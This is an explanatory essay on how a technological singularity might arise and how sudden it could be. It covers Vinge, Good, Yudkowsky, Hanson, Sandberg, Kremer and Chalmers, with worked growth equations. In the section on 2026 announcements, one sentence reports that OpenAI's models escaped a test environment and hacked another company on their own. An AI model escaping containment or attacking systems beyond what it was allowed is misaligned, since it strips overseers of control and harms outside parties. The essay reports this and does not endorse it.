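# How a Technological Singularity Might Come About, and Whether It Would Be Sudden

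## Vinge's Singularity and the routes he listed

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology produces minds more intelligent than humans, and those minds take over the work of further progress. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its name and its best-known form. He used "Singularity", capitalized, for the transition that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, though many people now use the word loosely for any very fast acceleration of technology. People have argued ever since about which technology would bring on the Singularity and whether it would take hours or decades.

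In *Who's Afraid of First Movers?*, Vinge (2012) recalled proposing the term on a panel in Pittsburgh in 1982. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 column in *Omni* magazine as his first published piece on the subject. He set out the full argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium.

### The claim of 1993

Vinge argued that progress will go much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drives it. Building minds is itself part of progress, so he saw no reason why the new minds would not create still more intelligent ones, and do it "on a still-shorter time scale". He called the result an "exponential runaway". The term slightly understates his claim, because exponential growth has a constant doubling time, and a series of similar improvements arriving at shorter and shorter intervals would be faster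 than exponential.

In a September 2005 talk, Vinge (2005) explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics, where it can be any place where some regularity breaks down, and from physics, where the rules change and an observer can know less about what lies beyond. His argument doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) said that events after the Singularity are as unimaginable to people as opera is to a flatworm.

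Vinge argued mainly by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because each variation has to succeed or fail in the world. Humans can run "what if" trials in their heads, which he wrote lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals.

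The analogy is weaker in its second half. Human foresight replaced trials in the world with trials in thought, but faster thought speeds up only the work people already do in their heads. A drug trial or a growing season takes as long as before unless the faster mind can simulate that too. Vinge did not estimate how much of technical progress consists of this kind of waiting.

Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific dates because a correspondent, Charles Platt, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising results within thirty years. He based his range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. That would be between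 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's range.

In comments from 2003, which the reprint *Technological Singularity* (2013) includes, Vinge said the range was still reasonable. In an essay for *The Singularity* (2008), a special report by Zorpette, Horgan and others in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he stood by 2030, provided that no catastrophe came first. Vinge (2010) repeated both dates in a talk at an AI conference. By 2012, though, he was calling the two numbers behind those dates, the hardware trend and the estimate of the brain's computing power, "highly dubious". As of December 2026, the range has four years left.

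### Von Neumann and Good

Vinge credited two predecessors. The first was the mathematician John von Neumann, whose remark survives only at second hand. In one sentence of *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his friend, Ulam (1958) mentions a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live. These, he wrote, seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs could not continue in their known form. Ulam did not date the conversation or make clear which of the two men chose the word "singularity". He placed the sentence directly after von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose their curiosity about science.

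The sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines, as Vinge noticed. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and without it he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

The second predecessor was the statistician I. J. Good, who supplied the mechanism. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM research lecture, already argued that people could set a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The famous version came out in 1965. Good had worked it up from talks in 1962 and 1963, according to his own note on the paper's origin, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument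 then runs as follows:

- Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
- An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
- There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, if it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

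The third step does not follow from the first two. If a machine can design a better machine, there will be one improvement and probably another after it. An explosion also requires that the gains not shrink, and the time between them not grow, as the easy improvements run out. Good did not argue for this assumption, and Vinge adopted it from him without much argument. Most of the later dispute about the speed of a Singularity is about whether it is true.

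Vinge went further than Good and argued that a superhumanly intelligent machine would not be a tool at all, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also dropped the assumption that the superhuman mind has to be a machine.

### Four routes, then five scenarios

The 1993 list had four routes: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological ways to improve the human intellect. In his 2008 essay Vinge listed five scenarios and expected the Singularity to come from some combination of them.

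| 2008 scenario | Entry in the 1993 list | What becomes superhuman | What must improve first | What would trigger the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | "Awake" computers | A machine | Hardware to at least the level of the brain, then software | An experiment that finally works, perhaps to the researchers' surprise |
| Intelligence amplification | Intimate interfaces | A person joined to a computer | Interfaces, until the computer's help comes as quickly as a memory | Usually no single event; Vinge also considered an abrupt version |
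| Biomedical | Improved natural intellect | A person with a better-working brain | Drugs and other treatments, with computing to support the biology | None named |
| Internet | Networks and their users | Humanity with its networks, computers and databases | Connectivity, bandwidth, stored data, computer speed | Possibly nothing that anyone could point to |
| Digital Gaia | No separate entry | The network of microprocessors embedded in everyday objects | Cheap processors, sensors and motors in most objects, all networked | Networking that becomes widespread enough for objects to act together |

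Vinge kept AI and the biomedical route almost unchanged in 2008. In 1993 he had used "intelligence amplification" for everything on the human side, including networks and interfaces, but he now used it only for interfaces. The larger change was that he split the network route into the Internet scenario, in which people are part of the superhuman mind, and Digital Gaia, in which they are not. In Digital Gaia, each object would carry a record of what and where it is, and would exchange data with neighbours a few metres away and through them with the rest of the world. Vinge had partly anticipated this in 1993, when he wrote that with networking in enough embedded systems, "our artifacts as a whole" might seem to have woken. By 2012 he guessed that the world was about five percent of the way to Digital Gaia.

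Vinge thought that in a pure Internet scenario, people could keep arguing about whether the Singularity had happened. Digital Gaia would be harder to deny, because the everyday physical world would behave strangely.

Vinge kept changing where he put biology. He listed it under amplification in September 2005 and separately in 2008, then left it out of the 2010 talk, saying that biological life "doesn't have legs" in this context. Whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software, is on neither list. When an audience member asked about it in 2012, Vinge said that copying a mind from a scan would need breakthroughs unlike anything in sight. He thought it more likely that human-level AI would come first, and that someone would then give one enough biographical detail to pass as a copy of a real person.

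In 2010 Vinge called the breadth of relevant projects one of the strongest arguments that the Singularity would happen. Only one route has to work, so this would be a good argument if the routes were independent, but they all depend on better computer hardware. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the first three depend on it in large part, and in 2003 he added that the biological one does too, indirectly. A long stall in hardware would set back all of them at once.

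### How sudden

In 1993, Vinge expected that the Singularity would probably come faster than any previous technical revolution because it involves a runaway process. He thought the event that started it would likely be unexpected, perhaps even to researchers who believed they were only adjusting some parameters. His only analogy for what would happen a month or two later, "or a day or two", was the rise of humankind.

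Another of Vinge's assumptions explains how the change could happen that fast. He expected software to be a harder problem than hardware, with many false starts, so self-aware machines would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. The first working program would then have spare computing power available, and could run fast or in many copies from the beginning.

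In his 2003 comments, Vinge described two speeds of takeoff, the transition from roughly human ability to superintelligence. A hard takeoff would take a few hundred hours, and a soft takeoff would take decades, perhaps more than a century. By September 2005 he had shortened both, to perhaps less than 100 hours for a hard takeoff, which would come without obvious precursors, and to years for a soft one. The date therefore matters when citing him, because a two-year transition is soft by the 2005 definitions but neither hard nor soft by those of 2003.

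His most specific case for a hard takeoff comes from the 2008 essay, in a passage that Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes at length. In it, a research group tries the possible settings of its general theory until one experiment gets things right, and the result transforms the world within hours. Vinge gave two reasons to take this seriously. One was the speed of malicious code such as the Slammer worm, which copied itself across the internet within minutes in 2003. The other was again the rise of humans, who could change things orders of magnitude faster than other animals.

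Neither argument supports a takeoff within hours. Slammer shows how quickly finished code can spread over existing machines, not how quickly a mind can improve itself. Early humans far outpaced other animals, but they took many thousands of years to do it, so the comparison supports a large change much better than a quick one. Gizmodo took Vinge to mean that a hard takeoff was probable, but in the passage itself he wrote of its "possibility".

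The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed with Vinge in the same special report. Brooks expected ordinary economic pressures to make machines gradually more intelligent, generation by generation, and wrote that the singularity "will be a period, not an event". Moravec had made a related objection as early as 1982. By Vinge's account thirty years later, Moravec said that a person who improved his own mind in step with the hardware would find the Singularity smooth and intelligible, and added, "I intend to ride that curve." If Moravec was right, how abrupt a Singularity looks depends partly on whether the observer's own mind is keeping pace with the hardware.

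Vinge's later talks moved some way in this direction. In 2010 he still said that watching the field felt like watching an avalanche and not a trend. But he allowed that amplification could proceed gradually, and he thought the Cambrian Explosion might be a better precedent than the rise of humans. In that period, about half a billion years ago, a great variety of complex animals appeared over millions of years. He suggested that the coming era could see as much variety in decades. The comparison also suggests that many kinds of mind would appear at around the same time, rather than a single runaway mind.

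### Which route would come first

In 1993 Vinge thought amplifying human intelligence was "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest development problems in humans, so building on people should be easier than working out "what we really are" and then constructing machines that replicate it. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

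The second part of this argument now looks wrong. Developers built current AI systems without working out what humans really are. They train large neural networks on large amounts of data, and the networks acquire abilities that nobody has explained in detail. Vinge came closer in 2003, when he named applying biological models to massively parallel systems as one of the two trends most worth watching.

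Vinge's opinion about the internet wavered within a single year. In the symposium paper he wrote that the internet, as a combined human and machine tool, was progressing fastest of all the amplification projects and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". In a revised text, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he kept the claim about fast progress but cut the prediction. He returned to the idea in 2012, saying there was a good chance that humans plus the internet would get there first. His evidence was crowdsourcing, in which large numbers of volunteers share out a task online. In some projects, volunteers had finished an analysis in about 100 hours when the organisers expected it to take a year. He had noted in 2010 that the human side of this route is limited to a few billion people, however good the network, while the machine side has much more room to grow.

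By 2005, Vinge was giving more weight to safety in choosing among the routes. He recommended amplification that year as a way of "trying for a soft takeoff", since it might let researchers keep up with events. He conceded a friend's objection that humans carry millions of years of violent evolutionary history, and that machines designed from scratch might be gentler. He liked the idea of a group mind made of people because it might be able to guide whatever came next. In 2012, he was most frightened by Digital Gaia, in which networked devices would run the physical world, because he expected such a world to be about as stable as the financial markets.

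### Signs that no Singularity is coming

Vinge listed symptoms of an approaching Singularity, including the automation of increasingly high-level work and the faster spread of radical ideas. Ordinary technical progress would also produce both, so they are poor tests, and the signs he gave that a Singularity was failing to arrive are more useful.

In 1993, Vinge thought the main sign that the Singularity would not happen would be hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s. A minority at the 1992 workshop suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of the day might be ten billion times less powerful than the brain. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had also argued, on other grounds, against the possibility of thinking machines. If any of them were right, engineers would fail to automate the increasingly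 complex work of chip design, and without enough designers, hardware would stop improving. People would have some very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence. Vinge thought they would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

Ten years later he decided that he had missed the strongest argument against a Singularity, which is software. Even with enough raw computing power, people might never manage to organise the parts into something superhuman. He gave this a half-joking formula, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) The greatest possible effectiveness *E* of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness *H* of the hardware under it:

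*E* = *k* · log *H*

where *k* is a constant. If *H* doubles every two years, *E* rises by the same fixed amount every two years, so exponential growth in hardware buys only linear growth in what software can do. Doubling *E* means squaring *H*. A program that needed a millionfold improvement in hardware to reach its present level would need a trillionfold improvement, measured from the same starting point, to become twice as effective. Vinge offered no data for the formula. It is a picture of what failure would look like.

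In April 2005, at the USENIX computing conference, Vinge (2005) described possible signs of such a failure, including growing software bloat with diminishing payoff and the collapse of enormous projects. By 2007 he had put these signs in order, starting with software projects that try to exploit new hardware and fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can hide it. Customers then stop asking for faster chips that nobody can use properly, and manufacturers slow down. Moore's law fails even though no physical barrier is in sight, and basic research in materials stagnates for lack of new computers to support it. Simple, regular components such as data storage are the last to stall. He called this period the Age of Failed Dreams, and imagined elderly enthusiasts in 2040 wandering their retirement homes and asking where the Singularity was.

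Vinge's sign that the software problem is insoluble is a slowdown in chip progress that starts with falling demand. A slowdown caused by physics or cost would delay a Singularity, but it would not show that the problem is insoluble. The levelling off that he had tentatively dated to the early 2000s did not come. In 2010 he reported that the largest computers were performing a thousand trillion operations per second and were still on Moravec's curve. Since then AI developers have wanted more chips than manufacturers could supply, the opposite of the falling demand he described.

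## What counts as a discontinuity, and how growth becomes super-exponential

Vinge's hard takeoff, over in a few hundred hours or less, sounds like a break in history. But people who call the Singularity a break or a "discontinuity" may mean any of four things:

- A formula for growth gives an infinite value at a finite date.
- Growth keeps speeding up, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before.
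- Some ability or quantity jumps well above what its earlier trend predicted.
- Humans can no longer predict or understand what comes next.

If growth reaches infinity at a finite date, its doubling times must shrink towards zero, but shrinking doubling times don't guarantee that it will. If successive doublings take a year, then half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, growth is super-exponential forever, but these times add up without limit, so the formula never reaches infinity. A jump above trend can happen without any acceleration, since the old growth rate can resume from a higher level. From here on, "discontinuity" means only such a jump, not a steep but unbroken rise.

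### Who means which

In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted believers in a Singularity into three schools. The first is Accelerating Change, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. The second is Vinge's school, the Event Horizon. Its strong claim is that predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as smart, just as predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves takes an equally good player. The third is the Intelligence Explosion, the school of Good and Yudkowsky himself. It holds that each improvement in intelligence triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, like fissions in a nuclear chain reaction.

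Yudkowsky complained that people mix the three schools together, although their strong claims conflict. For example, someone who extends Moore's law to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assumes that the period after that arrival is predictable, which the Event Horizon school denies. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace, which the Intelligence Explosion school denies.

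The chain reaction gives only exponential growth if every round of improvements takes equally long. For the doubling time to shrink, the rounds must also get faster. Yudkowsky expected them to, because the work would move from the timescale of neurons to that of transistors.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of "singularity". Only one involves progress that becomes infinite, and he found few people, if any, who think that plausible. Another is a phase transition to a new form of organisation, like the step from single cells to multicellular animals. A third is the inflexion point of an S-curve, where change is fastest and then begins to slow. Sandberg thought the word's mathematical sound had done harm because it let people dismiss the whole idea as unphysical.

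In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected about a dozen responses to Vinge in an online symposium. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the claims that progress becomes extremely fast, that superintelligence arrives, and that the future becomes unpredictable. He doubted the third even if the first two were true, since one could still expect, for example, that competing agents would behave with some economic rationality. Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas humans can already reason about many kinds of mind. Vinge kept his intuition that superhumans would be unknowable, but he conceded that a more level-headed view had come to seem more plausible to him. We can infer little about speed from unpredictability, since even the weather, which isn't growing, can't be forecast two months ahead.

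Steady progress can also look like a jump to observers. Sandberg built a small model from a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises linearly while human intelligence stays constant. People are poor at telling apart levels of ability far below their own, so they see almost no progress for a long time. When machine intelligence then crosses the narrow human range, it seems to jump.

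### Announcements that it has begun

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on a podcast released on 25 July 2026. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on their own. Altman had already written in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started", and he described progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. His podcast remark may therefore not mean that a sudden break had occurred, although it sounds that way.

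An exponential curve looks flat behind and steep ahead from every point on it. If technology had grown exponentially since 1800, someone in 1900 would have seen the same view. The view is therefore no evidence that the present is special. Altman would need to show that doubling times are getting shorter or that some measure has jumped above its trend.

By December Altman had moved the date. He said on a podcast released on 6 December that humanity is "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). He also called for limits on how fast and how far recursive self-improvement may go.

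Press coverage defines the singularity in different ways. ABC News took it to be the point at which AI can improve itself. Sanders described AI advancing so rapidly that humans can no longer control or understand it. In The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible*, it is the moment when AI becomes better than humans at generating results. The experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) answered no, because AI cannot yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter. Their reasoning counts against a singularity as ABC News defines it, but doesn't address The Jerusalem Post's definition.

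Other well-known figures have been even vaguer. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that humanity was in the foothills of the singularity, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dismissed it as an invented concept, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼：人类已经进入了“奇点”时代* (2026). Bostrom, quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, compared the transition to falling into a black hole, where everything still seems the same to a traveller crossing the horizon. If he is right, the Singularity could begin without any visible discontinuity, and it would be very hard to check anyone's claim that it had begun.

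### The growth equation

A single equation covers slowing, exponential and super-exponential growth:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* · *A*^*p*

Here *A* is the level of whatever is growing (such as technology), d*A*/d*t* is how fast it grows, and *k* sets the overall pace. The exponent *p* measures how strongly the present level feeds back into further growth. In this example, *A* starts at 1 and *k* is 0.5 per year.

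With *p* = 1, the growth rate is a constant percentage, and *A* doubles every 1.39 years. With *p* = 1.5, dividing both sides by *A*^1.5 and integrating gives 1/√*A* = 1 − *t*/4, which means

*A* = (1 − *t*/4)^−2

With *p* = 0.5, the same steps give *A* = (1 + *t*/4)^2.

| Year | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
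| 3 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 3.5 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

At *p* = 0.5, *A* still gains more each year than the year before, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The first takes 1.7 years, the second 2.3 and the third 3.3. At *p* = 1.5, the first four doublings take 1.17, 0.83, 0.59 and 0.41 years, each about 71 percent as long as the one before. This growth is called hyperbolic because infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, in this case exactly four years.

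The right-hand column has no jump before year 4. The curve passes through every value between 16 and 64, and anyone who knew the formula could have predicted each one. But someone who assumed exponential growth would still see a jump. *A* quadruples between years 2 and 3, so they would expect it to double to 32 in the next half-year, when it would in fact reach 64.

After the first year, the highest of the three columns is only about 14 percent above the lowest. With noisy data, nobody could tell at that stage which of the three futures was coming.

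### What decides the exponent

Hanson's contribution to the symposium shows where a high exponent might come from. He wrote that some people imagine an engineer repeatedly redesigning itself to be 1 percent smarter, and assume that the task stays equally hard. An engineer with twice the ability then finishes each step in half the time. Its percentage growth rate therefore rises in proportion to *A*, which makes *p* = 2, and its intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date.

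But the easy improvements may come first. If the work needed for the next 1 percent doubles whenever *A* doubles, the two effects cancel, *p* is 1 and growth is only exponential. If the work grows faster than that, *p* falls below 1. In these terms, Good assumed that *p* would not fall below 1.

Hanson thought experience favoured the lower exponents. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century without accelerating, and computer tools had made chip engineers far more productive without speeding up Moore's law. The chip example is better because chips help to design chips. The rise in IQ scores was barely a feedback loop, since most people with higher scores were not working on raising scores further.

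Some growth theorists reject *p* above 1 on principle, because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible. They also reject *p* below 1, because the formula then puts knowledge at zero at a finite date in the past (four years before the start in the example above). That leaves only *p* = 1, which makes exponential growth look like a law of nature. Sandberg objected that a model needn't hold for all time to be useful. The equations of gravity also produce singularities, and physicists take them as a sign that the theory stops applying there.

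A small change in feedback can determine whether *A* stays finite. Sandberg reported calculations by Moravec in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of *A*, a very weak kind of feedback. If the percentage growth rate is 1 + log *A*, then *A* grows as a double exponential, meaning its growth rate grows exponentially, but *A* stays finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. No realistic set of measurements could distinguish the two cases. The difference matters less than it seems, though, because both curves become too steep for any real process to follow.

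Under Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", growth keeps speeding up but does not reach infinity in a finite time. In his account, each stage of evolution or technology supplies better methods for the next, and success attracts more resources, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially. When one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. In his formula, knowledge grows in proportion to itself and to the supply of computing resources, which he assumes grows exponentially regardless of how much knowledge there is. Sandberg found it unclear why more knowledge would not also enlarge that supply. With any such feedback, Kurzweil's formula would reach infinity in a finite time.

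The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff modeled this feedback in 1985. He assumed that machines of near-human ability join the community of computer scientists, and that computing power per dollar doubles faster as the community grows, starting from a doubling time of four years. By Sandberg's figures, the community becomes infinite after 4.6 years at one level of spending on AI, after 11.1 years at a tenth of that spending, and after 21.5 years at a hundredth, so cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. This result depends on Solomonoff's assumption that adding computer scientists is enough to make chips improve faster, with no allowance for the time needed to build factories.

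### Adding a limit

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford raised the simplest objection in the 1998 symposium. He wrote that adding a "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that in reality there is always such a term because nothing works perfectly. Vinge replied that it would be interesting to see what form the resistance took.

Benford wrote no equation, but his point is easy to try on the example with *p* = 1.5. Suppose *A* cannot exceed a ceiling of 100:

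d*A*/d*t* = 0.5 · *A*^1.5 · (1 − *A*/100)

While *A* is small, the last factor is close to 1 and has little effect. As *A* nears 100, the factor shrinks towards zero and growth stops. The result is an S-curve. *A* reaches 16 after 3.13 years instead of 3. It grows fastest at 60, late in the fourth year, and is about 73 after 4 years, when the unlimited formula gave infinity. It passes 90 at 4.27 years and then slowly approaches 100.

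So the limit keeps *A* from becoming infinite, but the curve retains most of its steepness, and *A* still rises from 16 to 90 in a little over a year. How much the world changes depends on how high the limit is, and the early part of the curve gives almost no information about that.

The limit on growth may also move. In a model of cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, which Sandberg reviewed, larger cities produce more per person, so growth is super-exponential until resources run short, and the city then shrinks. An innovation that changes the limit starts a new round of growth. Each round is shorter than the last, so the city needs major innovations more and more often to avoid collapse. Over a long period, these separate bursts look like one accelerating curve, but growth could end after any of them.

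### The population that was due to become infinite

The best-known test of hyperbolic growth came due three weeks before the end of this review period, on Friday 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had named that date in *Doomsday* (1960), an article in the journal *Science*. They fitted a curve to estimates of world population over about two thousand years and found that it reached infinity on that day. In slightly simplified form, the curve is

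*N* = *C* / (*T* − *t*)

where *N* is the population, *T* the date of doomsday and *C* about 180 billion. This is the growth equation with *p* = 2. The population doubles each time the remaining time halves.

The curve fit well for a while. It gives about 2.7 billion people for 1960, when the actual population was about 3 billion, and 6.7 billion for 2000, when it was about 6.1 billion. For 2020 it gives 26 billion, more than three times the actual figure. On the predicted doomsday date, the actual population was a little over 8 billion.

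Human biology would have kept the population from following the curve all the way to doomsday, because eighteen months before that date it would have had to double in nine months, the length of a pregnancy. Growth departed from the curve much earlier. Sandberg dated the misfit from about 1970, shortly after the world's population growth rate had peaked at around 2 percent a year. As he had explained in the 1998 symposium, people have fewer children when those children are likely to survive and when they can count on a pension in old age. Education for women and changing ideas about family size also lowered birth rates.

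The economist Michael Kremer had meanwhile given a reason why the curve fitted for so long. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), he assumed that more people have more ideas, and that better technology lets the land feed more people. While incomes stay near subsistence, every advance turns into extra people, who make further advances. Sandberg reproduced the derivation. Technology *A* grows in proportion to itself and to population *L*:

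d*A*/d*t* = *B* · *L* · *A*

where *B* is a constant. If food output per person stays fixed, population has to rise along with technology, and substituting one into the other makes the growth of *L* proportional to *L*². That is von Foerster's hyperbola.

Kremer tested this on population estimates going back a million years. His figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1, 720 million in 1750 and 2.5 billion in 1950 imply average growth of about 0.04 percent a year over the ten thousand years before AD 1, and about 0.6 percent a year between 1750 and 1950. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by population, with Eurasia and Africa together first, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The regional comparison is better evidence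 than the population series because nobody chose the regions to fit a formula, but it includes only a handful of regions.

Kremer's equations also show why growth stopped being hyperbolic after 1970. Once richer people stopped having more children, *L* no longer rose with *A*. If *L* is constant, the equation above reduces to ordinary exponential growth (*p* = 1), which is slower than hyperbolic growth.

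Anything that restored the link could restart the acceleration. Sandberg pointed out that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if people can copy skilled minds, as they could with AI or whole brain emulation, because more output could again lead to more thinkers. He also reviewed a 1998 model by Hanson in which machines that can replace human workers raise economic growth at least tenfold, with doubling times in months, after a transition of a few years. This happens even though the model doesn't let technology improve faster as the economy grows.

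### Is the economy's record a curve or a staircase?

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted the same kind of equation, with random shocks added, to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BC to 2019. The model's median projection reaches infinity in 2047. Roodman did not take the infinity literally, and world economic growth has slowed from about 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in more recent decades. The model projects acceleration because growth has been faster in the modern era than in the distant past.

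In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson fitted much the same record, two million years of world product, with three periods of steady exponential growth. By Sandberg's account, these periods match the eras of hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years, and they fitted the data better than a hyperbola did. Each transition took less time than one doubling in the earlier period.

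The growth rate rose about 250-fold at the first change and about 140-fold at the second. A third step of similar size would cut the doubling time to between nine and sixteen days. If each mode lasts roughly the same number of doublings, that step would happen in the twenty-first century.

This would be a discontinuity in the growth rate rather than in output itself. Growth would jump far above trend within a few years, and no one could have predicted the jump from earlier growth figures. On a smooth hyperbola like Roodman's, by contrast, growth should speed up visibly beforehand.

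Two past steps are weak evidence for the size and date of a third. The estimate for the last mode is also less certain than its precise figure suggests. Doubling every 6.3 years means growing by more than 11 percent a year, about twice the world economy's growth rate in the 1960s. The fit therefore treats industrial-era growth as still accelerating toward its full rate.

Both readings rest on poor data. Estimates of the world's population in 10,000 BC run from about one million to ten million. Figures for early economic output are worse, because they depend largely on those population estimates combined with a guess at income per person. If that guess assumes that people lived near subsistence, it already assumes a good part of Kremer's model. With data this uncertain, fitting either a smooth curve or a staircase doesn't rule out the other.

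### Counting milestones

Kurzweil's most famous evidence is a list of turning points, from the origin of life to the computer, rather than economic data. He plots the gap between each turning point and the next. The gaps shrink towards the present, and he concludes that the rate of such "paradigm shifts" doubles every decade.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who had assembled the turning points from a variety of sources, drew a very different conclusion from them. He assumed that an event adds more complexity the sooner the next one follows, and found that an S-curve fitted best, with the present about halfway along. On his reading, change is now near its fastest and will slow down. When Kurzweil replotted the data as unending acceleration, Modis attacked Kurzweil's methods and questioned whether the sources were independent. The two could disagree this much because the first half of an S-curve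 looks like runaway growth.

The more serious problem is bias in choosing the milestones. As Sandberg noted, people know more about recent events and find them more dramatic, and they can easily pick milestones that fit their expectations, even without meaning to. A historian in 1900 would have listed the steam engine, the telegraph and the telephone close together at the end, and could have concluded that history was converging on 1900.

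As a result, such methods produce widely scattered dates. One formula for "mindsteps" in human thought, based on five data points, converges on 2053. A study of economic crises gives about 2080. An analysis of discoveries in physics puts the midpoint of an S-curve at 1925, which would mean that progress in physics was fastest about a century ago.

The choice of what to measure raises the same problem. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the 1998 symposium, observed that people pay most attention to whichever quantity is just about to peak. They first watched population, which followed its hyperbolic "law" until its growth slowed, then energy consumption, which slowed as well, and then expansion into space. By 1998 they were watching computer memory and speed. Chislenko recalled calculating with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five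 years.

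## The argument that intelligence can grow far beyond the human level

A growth curve can be very steep and still flatten out just above the human level. For the Singularity to come by any of Vinge's routes, four things have to be true:

- Minds far more capable than the best humans are possible.
- People can build such a mind, or become one.
- That mind is better than people at producing the next one, and the gains don't shrink too quickly.
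- It goes on to do so, with no disaster, shortage or ban in the way.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defended these assumptions in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers wrote "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

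1. Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++, or superintelligence. Chalmers took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so he could be right even if progress were slow. He also added "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

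Chalmers gave two arguments for equivalence. First, the brain is a machine made of law-governed parts, so people should eventually be able to copy its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to produce it too. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, which let him set aside whether such a machine would be conscious.

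The premise that AI can be extended beyond the human level depends on how people build the first AI. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce greater intelligence. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not more intelligent. Machine learning can be extended, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Developers built today's AI with machine learning, so the premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

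Amplification depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people build a system 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If its design ability is also 10 percent greater, it can build a system 10 percent more intelligent again, and so on. After 49 generations, intelligence has grown a hundredfold. The thesis only has to hold until systems reach superintelligence.

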